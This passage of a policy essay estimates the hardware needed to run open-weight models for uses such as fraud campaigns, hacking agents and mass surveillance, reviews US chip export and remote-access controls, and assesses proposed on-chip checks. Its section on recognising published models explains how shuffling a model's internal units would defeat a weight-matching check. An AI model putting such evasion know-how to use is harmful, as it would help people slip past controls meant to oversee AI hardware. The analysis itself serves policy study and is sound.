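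Four bits can represent only 16 different values, which is coarse for a weight that training has adjusted finely. Kimi K3 compensates with a format in which every 32 weights share a scale factor, so the 16 values can cover whatever range those 32 need. The scale factors add about a quarter of a bit per weight. According to *Kimi K3*, a profile by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, Moonshot applied this rounding during the later stages of training, which lets the model adapt to it, and kept sensitive parts such as the attention layers at higher precision. Rounding can still make a model perform worse. The *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* from vLLM, a free program that runs models, covers 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Mistral's previous large model. It recommends the 4-bit version only for conversations shorter than 64,000 tokens and the 8-bit version for anyone who plans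 to fine-tune.

Working memory holds a record of the conversation so that the chips don't have to process all the earlier text again for each new token. In Kimi K3, 24 of the 93 layers each store about 576 numbers per token, or about 28 kilobytes in total at two bytes per number. The other layers keep a summary of fixed size. A conversation of a million tokens therefore needs about 28 gigabytes, which is small compared with the 1,400 gigabytes of weights. But a hundred such conversations at once would need 2,800 gigabytes, twice as much as the weights.

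Engineers have been shrinking this record. For a million tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro needs a tenth of the working memory that DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 needed, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Memory still limits busy servers. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a test with 384 coding sessions running at once, in which Nvidia's B300 chip got through more work than the B200 because it has 50 per cent more memory.

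### Models that use a few of their weights at a time

Mistral Large 4, like the other leading open-weight models, is a mixture-of-experts model. It uses 52 billion, or 5 per cent, of its weights for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts, or alternative blocks of weights, in nearly every layer and picks 16 of them for each token, along with two that it always uses. Using only some of the weights greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts and so all of them have to be quickly accessible.

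The table gives the sizes of four open-weight models, based on the weight counts on Mistral's page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card and DeepSeek's model card for its V4 models. The chip counts are for 80-gigabyte chips and make no allowance for working memory.

| Model | All weights | In use per token | Size at 8 bits | Chips | Size at 4 bits | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 285 billion | 13 billion | 285 GB | 4 | 143 GB | 2 |
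| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 1,050 GB | 14 | 525 GB | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1,600 GB | 20 | 800 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2,800 GB | 35 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. DeepSeek's instructions for running the current version of V4 Pro use a single server with four GB300s, which have 288 gigabytes each. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, far more than it takes to hold the weights. The extra chips leave room for more conversations, which suits a company with many customers, but someone who wants the model for private use doesn't need them.

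Mixture-of-experts models can even run without AI chips. To produce each token, a machine has to read only the weights in use, which total 26 gigabytes for Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits. A large ordinary server can hold the whole model in main memory and read about 500 gigabytes a second, so it could write up to 19 tokens a second, faster than most people read. It would be much worse at processing long documents, which requires more arithmetic. At 5 trillion operations a second, 27,000 tokens would take over nine minutes.

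### What a server produces

A chip that serves one person spends much of its time fetching weights, and it could use the same weights to process many people's tokens with little extra work. Operators therefore process requests in batches, which slows each user's answer. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* measured this trade-off in the summer of 2026. A B200 chip handled 208 tokens a second in total when each user received 200 a second, and 1,905 when each user received 100.

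At 50 tokens a second per user, still several times reading speed, each chip handled 1,599 tokens a second. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so only a ninth of the tokens handled were output. A server with eight of these chips would therefore generate about 1,400 tokens a second, enough to serve 28 people at once. In a day it would generate about 120 million tokens, as much text as 1,200 books. At the hourly prices that SemiAnalysis lists, from $1.73 to $2.60 per chip, renting the server costs between $10,000 and $15,000 a month. Renting it for only a few days may cost more per hour.

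Many of the more worrying uses involve agents, in which a model repeatedly chooses a step, such as running a command, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the model. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, some 200 turns long, and counts how many agents a system can run at once without slowing down too much. Requests in the test average 27,000 tokens. Nvidia reports that at 30 tokens a second its GB300 ran 57.5 agents per chip and its older H200 ran 1.4. By those figures, a server with eight H200s runs 11 agents, and a rack of 72 GB300s runs about 4,100.

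The gap between the two chips is probably smaller than this forty-fold figure. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 system, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement. The GB300 result also comes from a full rack, whose 72 chips share work over very fast links, so four of them in a single server would run fewer agents per chip.

Agents are much cheaper to run on newer chips. Figures in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* imply a price of about $2.30 an hour for a GB300. At that price, a rack would cost about $120,000 a month, or $29 per agent. With H200s at an assumed $2 an hour each, the monthly cost would be about $1,000 per agent. A limit on the number of chips somebody may have is therefore a poor measure of how much work they can do unless it also accounts for the type of chip.

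### More computing for better results

People can get better results from the same weights by using more computing power on each task, for example by letting the model reason longer before it answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have three reasoning settings. In the company's tests of August 2025, the larger model solved about half the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition at the lowest setting and more than nine in ten at the highest, where it wrote far more tokens per problem.

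Another way is to make many attempts at once. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, solved 71 per cent of the previous year's problems from the same competition with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent but required about 64 times as much computing.

Repeated attempts help more when someone can recognise a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

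1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts will succeed at least once 95 per cent of the time. A hacker can use repeated attempts because a program can tell whether a break-in worked, though a hundred failures may also alert the target. Repetition is much less useful to someone designing a pathogen, who would need laboratory work to check each design. Attempts by the same model also tend to fail for the same reasons, so this calculation often overstates the benefit.

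Longer reasoning can partly make up for a smaller model. According to DeepSeek, V4 Flash reasons about as well as V4 Pro when it can use more tokens, but it is slightly worse at knowledge and the most complex agent work. At 4 bits, V4 Flash takes up less than a fifth of the memory that V4 Pro does. Someone with two or three chips could therefore wait longer for answers instead of buying a server.

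Better training, by contrast, reduces the computing that each task takes. On one set of coding tasks, the leading open-weight models use millions of tokens per task. Mistral says that Large 4 matched the best of them, GLM-5.3, with 47 per cent fewer tokens. On a test of command-line work, three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score from 28 to 41 per cent and cut the tokens it wrote by 30 per cent. These are Mistral's figures for its own model, but they show that the hardware needed for a given task can change within a month, even when the chips stay the same.

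### One server or thousands of chips

The table compares different uses at these rates. It assumes that the B200 processes text at the 1,599 tokens a second measured above and that agents run at the rates Nvidia gives. The workload sizes are assumed round numbers.

| Use | Work assumed | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| One long answer | 1,000 tokens | one server for 20 seconds |
| Personalised fraud | a million emails of 500 tokens each | one server of 8 B200s for four days |
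| A small hacking operation | 10 agents | 8 H200s |
| A large group of agents | 10,000 agents | 174 GB300s or 7,100 H200s |
| Mass surveillance | 20,000 tokens a day from each of 50 million people | 7,200 B200s |
| A very large workforce of agents | a million agents | 17,400 GB300s or 714,000 H200s |

The emails would cost little to generate. The server would read roughly 4,000 tokens about each recipient before writing, and the whole campaign would take less than a week of rented time. Fraud on this scale reaches many people but needs little computing because each message is short.

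Surveillance takes much more hardware because a government has to process everything people say, including conversations that turn out not to interest it. The assumed 20,000 tokens is roughly what one person speaks and writes in a day. At the lowest price above, 7,200 chips would cost about $9 million a month, which many governments could afford if they could get the chips. A government could use fewer chips by making a first pass with V4 Flash, which uses about a quarter as many weights per token as V4 Pro and so might need about 2,000. If the government processed only text messages, at 2,000 tokens per person per day, V4 Pro would need about 720.

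The hardware needed for automated research is harder to estimate. Running 5,000 research agents would take only 87 GB300s at Nvidia's rate, fewer than two racks. If each agent made 64 attempts at every step, the total would rise to about 5,600 chips. AI research also needs chips for its experiments, because testing a new training method requires training a model with it. Repeating a run the size of GPT-4's would occupy 5,500 chips for twelve weeks. Agents doing chemistry research would instead have to wait for laboratory equipment, which more chips would not speed up.

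The number of chips a use requires is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A single answer that helps someone make a pandemic virus could lead to more deaths than any number of fraudulent emails. Scarce hardware therefore holds back governments and large companies more than small groups with one harmful plan. Nuclear controls, by contrast, hold back small groups more than governments, and may have achieved most against terrorists.

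Gretzinger argues in *The Chip, Not the Code* that running a model is much harder to restrict than training one, and that people in many countries could run one together so that no government could switch it off. This is plausible for people who can wait for their answers. Seventeen gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each could hold Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits, and each machine would have to send only a few thousand numbers to the next for each token. But every token has to go through all 17 cards in turn, so with a delay of 50 milliseconds per step, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 14 minutes. The network could work on several conversations at once, but an agent that needed 200 turns of that length would take two days. Gretzinger's point therefore holds for occasional questions, but not for most of the lower half of the table, where the work needs thousands of fast chips.

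The boundary also moves as running a model gets cheaper. Gomes cites Stanford's finding that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024, and the research organisation Epoch AI's finding that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper and sellers accept lower margins, so the number of chips needed for a fixed task does not fall as fast. If that number fell by only a factor of three a year, surveillance that needs 7,200 chips now would need 800 after two years.

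### When a gaming card is enough

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far models that run on a single consumer graphics card lag behind the best models. It compared the scores of frontier models with those of open-weight models small enough to run on the best gaming card of the time, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and then cost about $2,000 to $2,500. The small models reached the same scores 6 to 12 months later. If that lag still holds, a capability that first appears in December 2026 will run on a gaming card between June and December 2027.

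The estimate is based on benchmark scores, and Epoch AI cautioned that the real delay may be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The estimate also predates the agent work that now uses so much computing power. A model can answer exam questions as well as last year's best models and still lose track of a task that takes hundreds of steps.

Memory is part of the reason. Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, published in 2025, takes up 16 gigabytes when each weight is stored in 4 bits, which leaves half of an RTX 5090's memory for working memory. The model needs about 260 kilobytes for each token of a conversation, so the card can hold about 60,000 tokens, or twice that if the owner stores them at lower precision. The longest requests in the Artificial Analysis test run to 131,000 tokens. Kimi K3 needs only 28 kilobytes per token,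 which suggests that more efficient designs will ease this limit. The card would still run only a few agents at a time, too few for a workforce, even if a small model matched a large one in every other respect.

Small models also store fewer facts, since a 16-gigabyte file has less room for them than a 525-gigabyte one. Reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never stored. A search engine helps, although the retrieved pages take up working memory and the model has to be able to interpret them. A narrow subject needs little room, however. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues retrained in biology would take up only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

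## What chip and cloud controls constrain after a release

American export controls restrict sales of the most powerful chips, mainly to China, and since November 2026 they have also restricted large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. After a model's weights are published, these controls can still slow the training of the next open-weight model and limit how many people use the published one at once. They do little to constrain a small group with its own copy, because it needs so little hardware.

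### The chip rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first rule, of October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip exceeded limits on both its speed and how quickly it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links on its A100 and H100 chips and legally sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history by the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises BIS for relying too much on link speed and underestimating how far a developer could get with larger numbers of weaker chips.

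BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. BIS now relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 no matter how slow its links are. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence, as do some weaker chips with high performance for their area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from passing chips on to China.

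Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368. It does less than a sixth as much arithmetic as an H100 but reads its memory slightly faster, and generating answers (inference) depends heavily on memory speed. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training more than inference until April 2025, when BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 too. BIS started granting licences that summer, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip, so the Chinese government caused part of the country's shortage itself.

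In January 2026 BIS replaced its general policy of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits. Besides the commitment on undisclosed transfers of weights, BIS capped a seller's shipments of a product to China at half its US sales of that product, measured in TPP. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy is hard to enforce and gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. In November, Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row* described Nvidia as having lost access to China's domestic chip market, so the policy may have produced few sales so far.

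### The rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy chips could rent them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes an early case in which iFlyTek used Nvidia's A100s through cloud companies. Data centres in Southeast Asia later expanded partly to serve such customers. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and could supply a third by the end of 2027.

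BIS (2026) announced that the new rule was meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, took effect on 19 November. It requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips or servers to some foreign data centres. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

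Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the advanced chips the companies can access. BIS counts chips in different data centres together if the sites share work as a unified whole, even if only a network connects them. An operator therefore cannot lower its total by splitting one cluster between two buildings. A customer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, but if it trained one model across all of them, BIS could argue that the sites had become linked.

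Sellers must also obtain information about who rents from the data centre and who owns those renters. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so renting through a middleman does not avoid it.

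The duty continues after a sale, so a foreign operator that already has the chips needs a licence before it begins renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS made an exception for systems that only recommend products or content. WilmerHale notes that systems that generate new content do not qualify, so a Chinese company could use the exception to rank videos but not to run a chatbot.

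Another provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's.

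### Whether BIS may regulate a service

Since 2009, BIS has advised that supplying computing power is not an export. The new rule makes a large exception to that advice, although the law has not changed. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. The Act would give BIS explicit authority, but the Senate has not passed it.

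BIS's best argument is that it is regulating the chips, which remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. The EAR already define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user, and BIS treats a switch to a forbidden use as such a transfer. A data centre operator could answer that its chips neither move nor change hands when a customer logs in from Shanghai. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not specify which prohibition a licence for existing services would lift.

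BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Yet its May 2025 guidance, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), treated training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use. That description is odd because BIS now considers such training to have been illegal already in many cases.

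The announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. This suggests that BIS, which is responsible for enforcing the rule, may have been reluctant to issue it, though it does not make the rule invalid.

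### How much fits under the threshold

National Law Review calculates that exceeding the threshold takes 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. With newer chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s. The table uses the earlier estimates to compare the threshold with the hardware that various uses would need.

| Use | Hardware | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A private copy of Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits per weight | 8 H100s (one server) | 1% |
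| Kimi K3 on the minimum number of chips Moonshot recommends | 64 B200s | 19% |
| 10,000 coding agents | 174 GB300s | 78% |
| Training DeepSeek V3 in eight weeks | 2,048 H800s | 2.7 times |
| A run the size of GPT-4's in twelve weeks | 5,500 H100s | 7 times |
| Surveillance of 50 million people | 7,200 B200s | 22 times |
| A million agents | 17,400 GB300s | 78 times |

A company that stayed just under the threshold with 757 H100s could repeat V3's training in about five months. If it started from V3's published base version, it would need eight days to repeat the later training that produced R1. The threshold therefore does little to prevent a company from adapting a published model.

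TPP also poorly predicts how many people or agents a cluster can serve. A cluster of 757 H200s and three racks of GB300s both fall just under the threshold, but at the rates Nvidia reports, the H200s would run about 1,060 coding agents and the GB300s about 12,400.

The rule deliberately leaves much else uncovered. A company in France with no Chinese parent may rent any number of chips from a data centre and use them to serve Kimi K3 to its customers, but that data centre would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to Moonshot for the same purpose. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, even if they have Chinese customers, although The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* predicts that large American cloud companies will avoid that business. The rule also does not limit what Chinese companies do with chips they already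 have in China.

### Training the next open model

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A company may prefer to blame a ban for its weaknesses, but DeepSeek was more specific in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, where it attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less training compute than the leading closed models.

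Chinese factories have filled only part of the gap. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 output was about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, and expected the share to fall to 2 per cent by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. Huang's point that Huawei had a record year is consistent with these estimates, since a company can sell all its chips without making enough to meet demand. According to Business Standard, DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, while other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for most training.

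The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. If all the chips were H100s, 140,000 could carry out 25 training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, each lasting twelve weeks, while 10,000 would be enough for only one.

The numbers from court cases are firmer but much smaller. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, nearly enough for a training run of GPT-4's size. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China. They allege that the group set up dummy servers for inspectors to find, the same kind of deception that the IAEA's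 sampling formula is meant to detect.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which BIS does not allow into China. The claim is unconfirmed, and the companies could have rented the chips abroad. If the claim is true, it is evidence of weak enforcement, but it also suggests that these companies still need American chips to keep up.

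A simple calculation shows how much delay the new rule could cause. If a country loses a share s of its computing power, and the total doubles every d months, it takes

d × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

months to get back to where it was. Suppose that China's total doubles every twelve months. Losing all the rented capacity, 24 per cent, would then cost it almost five months, and losing a third would cost seven. The average delay would probably be shorter, because some data centres will get licences and some companies will find other chips. A developer that does most of its training on rented Nvidia chips could lose much more time.

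### Serving a published model

The signs of shortage are clearest where Chinese companies run models for many customers. In February 2025, after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company stopped accepting new payments for its API for almost three weeks because it lacked server capacity. In January 2026 Z.ai cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level, and the next month raised prices by at least 30 per cent. Export controls may not explain all of this, since sudden popularity can overload any company and American developers also ration access.

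That January, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research on its next models. A shortage of chips for serving customers therefore creates a more lasting problem by also slowing training, which uses the same hardware.

Publishing a model's weights partly makes up for its developer's shortage of chips. Hosting companies elsewhere can run the model on chips the developer could not buy, and their customers put no load on the developer's machines. Chip controls therefore limit Moonshot's sales more than they limit the use of its models. They may even give a company that is short of chips another reason to publish, besides winning users and a reputation.

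Inside China, a hosting company has as much trouble getting chips as the developer does, so the controls are more effective there at limiting the total number of users and agents. They are less likely to stop government projects such as mass surveillance, because the government could take priority over ordinary companies if it wanted the chips badly enough.

### A small group with one server

A criminal group in a country without an arms embargo can legally rent a server. Even a Chinese company could rent one at a foreign data centre and use at most a few per cent of the threshold. Chip controls are therefore least effective against groups this small, whereas nuclear controls have probably worked best against them.

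Checks on cloud customers could help a little. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, but it had not finished the rule when the Biden administration ended. A record of who rented a server would help investigators after an attack but would prevent few attacks, because a server writing fraudulent emails looks much like one answering customers' questions unless the cloud company reads the text. Checks would also miss anyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

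### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Developers with too few chips can use distillation to reduce the computing they need. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling OpenAI's models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese company MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April the White House accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

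The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the White House's charge as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation in its 2025 *Nature* paper, saying that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it collected contained many of them. Other critics called Anthropic hypocritical, because it had downloaded pirated books for its own training collection and had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Their criticism is about fairness and does not address how much the Chinese companies gained.

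They probably gained more in data and know-how than in computing power. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. At $15 per million tokens, a common price for a strong model at the time, the answers would have cost $480,000. That is cheap for a large set of worked examples that a developer would otherwise have to commission from experts or produce by trial and error. But the developer still needs a capable base model to train on them, and must either use thousands of chips to build one or start from someone else's published weights.

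Chip controls do nothing to prevent distillation, because the stronger model's answers arrive over the internet. The company that owns that model can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. It loses that option if it publishes the weights, because anyone with enough chips can then generate training examples in private, limited only by their hardware.

### What DeepSeek's success shows

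Critics such as Huang consider the controls a failure, given how strong Chinese open-weight models have become. They argue that, because chips were scarce, Chinese companies learned to use them more efficiently and Huawei gained customers it would not otherwise have had. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, quoted in Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom*, expects the November rule to cause a severe short-term shortage but to speed up the separation of the American and Chinese industries.

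Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek trained V3 on good chips. It used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so they see V3's success as evidence of a mistake in the 2022 rule. They add that efficient methods also help companies with more chips, which can apply them to larger training runs. In their view, the controls delay each new Chinese model and limit how widely Chinese companies can offer it, but were never going to stop China from building good models.

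The record cannot settle the dispute, because Chinese companies have always had at least one large source of American chips. They could buy H800s and later H20s, and until last month they could rent better chips abroad, which was widely believed to be legal. Supporters are right that nobody has yet tried a control without such gaps. But a control that always has a loophole is weak in practice, so they cannot explain every strong Chinese model by pointing to another one. There is better evidence that the controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get, including closed order books, higher prices and complaints from engineers.

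The next year should provide a better test. If Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips in February and DeepSeek still trains a V5 on Huawei hardware that comes close to the best American models, limits on quantity matter less than their supporters believe. A long delay, or a return to Nvidia chips, would support their case. Smuggling could spoil the test. Mint reports that Washington is sending more export-control officers to its embassies, but also says that data centres in Malaysia that lose their Chinese tenants could rush to smuggle the chips into China.

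## Chips that would check what they run

Export rules affect who receives a chip, but an ordinary chip runs whatever its owner loads, including a published model that someone has trained to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some researchers therefore want to build the control into the chip. Gomes argues that developers could then keep publishing weights, because the machines running them would follow rules that outsiders can verify. Gomes thinks that restricting open weights without such an alternative would push users towards unsupervised copies and leave most countries dependent on foreign servers. Only 30 countries had public cloud centres with AI chips, according to a 2024 count that Gomes cites.

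### Where a chip is

The leading way to find a chip relies on the speed of light. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip cannot be further away than

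distance = 300 km × t / 2

Suppose a chip in a Kuala Lumpur data centre, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore, replies to that server in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delays, so inspectors would repeat the test and use the fastest result. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away than it is but not nearer, unless someone extracts its key and uses it to reply from another machine in Malaysia.

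AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 landmarks, and says that Nvidia could add location verification to existing chips with a firmware update. Chips packed in crates cannot reply, however, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method gives little information during shipping and storage. It suggests using the method to decide when to send inspectors.

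### What a chip is running

In attestation, a chip produces signed evidence about its own state. Nvidia offers this in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres. Software on each server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, the chip signs them, and a remote service compares them with the expected values. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not which model the chip is running.

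Attesting a workload would require more of the chip, which would have to run a program in protected memory and sign a report of what it ran. A developer could then prove that a model had passed a certain safety test without showing anyone the weights. For training, the chips would record a hash of the weights at intervals. Inspectors could later repeat a few stretches of the run and check that the resulting weights match the next recorded hash. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which rules out using it for any large training run.

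These methods suit an owner who wants to prove what a cluster ran. To prove that it ran nothing else, the owner has to account for all of its time. If the declared jobs explain 98 per cent of what 10,000 chips could have done in a month, the remainder equals the work of 200 chips. That is too little to train a frontier model in a month, but enough to run a published one on each of 25 servers.

### Permission to run

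A chip with an operating licence stops working properly unless someone keeps renewing the licence. In a design by the engineer James Petrie, which Ansari describes, the chip generates a random number and the licensing authority signs it. The chip checks the signature and adds to an allowance that its calculations use up. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. Petrie would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling some essential function. Ten thousand of these circuits, with about 40,000 transistors each, would take up half a per cent of an H100. In a version that RAND studied, a chip whose licence expires slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Owners of machines with no internet connection could have licences delivered by hand.

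A chip could also block particular kinds of work. Al Ramiah and colleagues list caps on the total number of operations and "model locking" as possibilities. Another proposal would allow fast links only within a fixed set of approved chips, so that nobody could combine them into a larger cluster.

Ansari rates twenty such mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives the ratings that matter most here.

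| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Deployable now |
| Software location checks and a registry of chips | Near-term engineering |
| Attesting a chip with existing commercial features | Near-term engineering |
| Attesting what a chip ran, or counting its operations | Needs research |
| Licences and off-switches built into the chip | Needs research |
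| Training that starts only when several parties sign | Speculative |
| Limits inside the chip on its links to other chips | Speculative |

The mechanisms closest to being used can establish where a chip is and whether it is genuine, while those that would control what it computes mostly exist only as proposals.

### The comparison with permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code from a higher authority. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, largely because it kept weapons on allied territory, where foreign troops or a rogue officer might have seized one. Sastry and colleagues propose that a chip should carry out certain instructions only after several parties have signed them, and they compare this to permissive action links, a comparison Gomes repeats. The military also has a rule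 that two people must act together, but that rule is separate from the lock.

Both devices separate possession from use. A customer could own a chip, just as an allied base could hold a bomb, but be unable to use it without permission from whoever issues the codes.

Chip locks would operate in very different circumstances, though. American troops guarded the weapons, so a lock had to resist a thief only until they recovered the bomb, whereas the buyer of a chip can take it apart in private for years. A bomb also has only one use, and every attempt to arm it needs approval, but a chip does mostly harmless work, and its lock would have to identify the harmful work. Keeping a bomb locked on an ordinary day disrupts nothing, while a hospital whose chips miss a renewal loses a service it depends on.

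For released weights, the comparison fails mainly because a permissive action link is attached to the warhead itself, whereas a chip lock is separate from the model, so anyone who holds the weights can move them to a machine without a lock. Encrypting weights so that they work only on certain chips would be a closer equivalent, but a developer gives up that protection by publishing them.

### Recognising a published model

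A chip receives programs and tables of numbers, with no reliable label to identify their model. File hashes are too easily changed to serve as one, but a looser comparison could work better. A security circuit could store 10,000 weights from secret positions in a forbidden model and compare them with the weights in the same positions of the model the chip is running. If the weights follow a bell curve, rounding them to the best 16 values, as 4-bit storage does, leaves a correlation of about 0.995 with the originals. An unrelated model's correlation would almost always be within 0.03 of zero. Lower precision alone would therefore not hide a model, and neither would light fine-tuning.

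Shuffling the model's internal units would disguise a copy, because the correlation with the original weights would drop to about zero. Undoing the shuffle would take far more of the original weights than a small circuit can hold. The circuit would also need the correct memory location of each weight, which depends on software the owner controls. None of Ansari's twenty mechanisms tests for a disguised copy.

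A regulator could instead let chips run only models with an approved signature. Any altered copy would fail that check, including harmless adaptations. Scientific programs would also need approval, because they multiply tables of numbers just as models do, and an approved program that accepts any table could be used to run a forbidden model. A list of approved models might suit a cloud company that offers a few dozen of them, but on general-purpose chips every programmer would need official approval to run new code.

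Gomes asks for less, proposing three rules to begin with:

1. Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
2. Models trained with roughly frontier amounts of compute would run only as registered copies.
3. Chips would report their compliance at regular intervals and lose some capability if they did not.

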